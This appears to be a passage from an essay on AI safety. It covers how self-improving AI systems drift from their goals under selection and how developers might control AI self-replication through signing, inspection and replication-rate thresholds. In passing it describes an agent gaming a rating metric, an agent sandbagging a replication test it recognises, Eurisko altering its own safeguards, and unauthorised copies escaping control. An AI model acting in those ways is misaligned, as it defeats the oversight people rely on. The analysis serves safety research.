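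This argument is strong for a system that has finished changing, like Harris's locked copies. It is much weaker for a system that is still improving, because deliberate changes replace copying errors as the source of variation. A checksum can confirm that the intended version was installed, but not that it was the version the system needed.

Copying a goal exactly doesn't guarantee that behaviour will stay the same. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep customers satisfied, which it measures by their ratings. An early version can raise ratings only by solving problems. A more capable version with the same stored goal finds that it can also raise them by discouraging unhappy customers from leaving a rating.

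The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued that a self-modifying system might preserve its goals approximately, even if it can't guarantee to keep them exactly the same. Whether that is good enough depends on how the small changes add up. Suppose each redesign shifts the goals by 1 per cent of the distance that would make them unacceptable. If the direction is random each time, 100 redesigns would typically cover 10 per cent of that distance, and it would take about 10,000 to cover all of it. If selection pushes every shift in the same direction, 100 redesigns would cover all of it, which would take about eight years at one redesign a month but only about four days at one an hour.

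The system could limit this drift by comparing every new version with the original goals instead of with the previous version. But it would have to judge a successor more capable than itself, which is the same problem people have in judging AI. Turchin describes this as a conflict between parent and child. Each version is at risk from the next, which may have different goals or treat its parent as a rival.

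A system that took this problem seriously might delay improving itself until it had found a solution, which would slow a takeoff. Waiting works best for a system without rivals. In a population, versions that redesigned themselves without waiting could improve faster and leave more successors, so selection would favour them even though the cautious ones had good reasons to wait.

Boudry and Friederich are more optimistic about self-directed evolution. They expect a highly capable AI to plan its own development with at least as much foresight as human breeders have. They offer this as a reason to doubt that natural selection would make AI selfish, but they don't claim that a self-directing AI would be safe for people. Their argument also requires the AI to understand the effects of its changes, and an AI that chose its successors using a poor test would lack some of that foresight.

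Remmelt Ellen argues in *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* that no algorithm could remove evolution from the world. An advanced AI could introduce new code, but that code would still be subject to selection, like all physically stored code, and selection would favour whichever code ended up existing more. The argument applies to copying errors and to anything else in the system whose effects on the world change how much of that code persists.

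Selection changes a population only as far as heritable differences affect survival or reproduction. In Price's equation, the selection term is zero when all the copies are identical, however many survive. Ellen is right that a system can't exempt its code from selection by deciding to, but it can remove variants faster than they spread. If a faulty component makes two copies per round and internal checks delete 60 per cent of them, it leaves 0.8 copies on average and dies out.

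Those checks are most vulnerable to a variant that alters them. Eurisko's heuristics could modify its safeguards until Lenat blocked them from changing some of the code. An advanced system would have the same choice between freezing some of its parts and leaving them open to improvement. It could also suppress competition among its memories by storing exact copies and changing them only after testing the whole system, but this would slow its learning.

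Goal preservation could therefore stop evolution in a system that can check its own changes and will forgo some improvements. It gives less protection earlier, when systems can rewrite themselves but don't yet understand the results. It also doesn't help people if the preserved goals are harmful.

### Controlling what can reproduce

Müller and colleagues recommend that people keep centralised control over AI reproduction, control that is "absolute and complete" in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They would also treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merged models as genetic material. A developer who controls only copies of the main model could miss a harmful trait that spreads through a small add-on.

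Complete control is possible if a model stays on one company's servers and those servers are secure, but not once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Regulators could then still restrict large computing services or prohibit the release of agents that copy themselves, but they couldn't recall every copy of the model.

Rana and Singh want an evolvability assessment that examines five properties of an AI agent and the software around it: heredity, variation, selection, whether the agent can start new instances of itself, and what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud accounts or robots. An agent that meets the first three conditions in a sealed experiment might become much more dangerous when someone gives it a cloud account.

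They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Before release, developers would have to show that the agent can't obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Independent logs would record its risky actions, and shutdown tests would check that people can still stop it in unfamiliar conditions.

They also require every version to carry a digital signature that the developer can revoke. The developer would calculate a checksum for an approved version and sign it with a secret key, and servers would run only versions with a valid signature. Any edit would change the checksum and invalidate the signature. This would stop unapproved variants from running on servers that perform the check, but not on other computers. It would also be hard to apply to an agent that updates its memory after every task.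 Developers would have to approve each update or leave the memory unsigned, and an unsigned memory could still carry heritable changes.

Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are rules that an agent either meets or breaks. A numerical threshold could use m, the average number of unauthorised successors that each copy leaves. If m stays below 1, a single escape leads on average to a total of

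1 / (1 − m)

copies, including the first. That is about 1.05 copies when m is 0.05, 2 when it is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit.

Developers could estimate m by giving an agent many chances to copy itself in a sealed network. If it made one working copy in 10 of 200 trials and none in the rest, m would be about 0.05 under those conditions. They would need a wide safety margin, because the open internet has different weaknesses and the next version might copy itself more successfully. An agent might also hold back if it recognised the test, so a low result wouldn't be enough by itself.

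Faster improvement makes all of these controls harder to maintain. Suppose a team has 100 hours a month for inspecting new versions. It can spend all 100 hours on one version if versions appear monthly, but only about eight minutes on each if they appear hourly. If the team instead spends two weeks inspecting one of the hourly versions thoroughly, another 336 will appear in the meantime. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one had done so.

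Developers could require each generation to pass inspection before it makes the next. If each inspection took two weeks, a lineage could produce at most 26 generations a year, however quickly its agents wrote code. AI inspectors could shorten the wait, though they might share the faults of the agents they inspect. A developer who skipped inspection could produce a new generation every hour, so the rule would work only if it applied to everyone who could run such a lineage.
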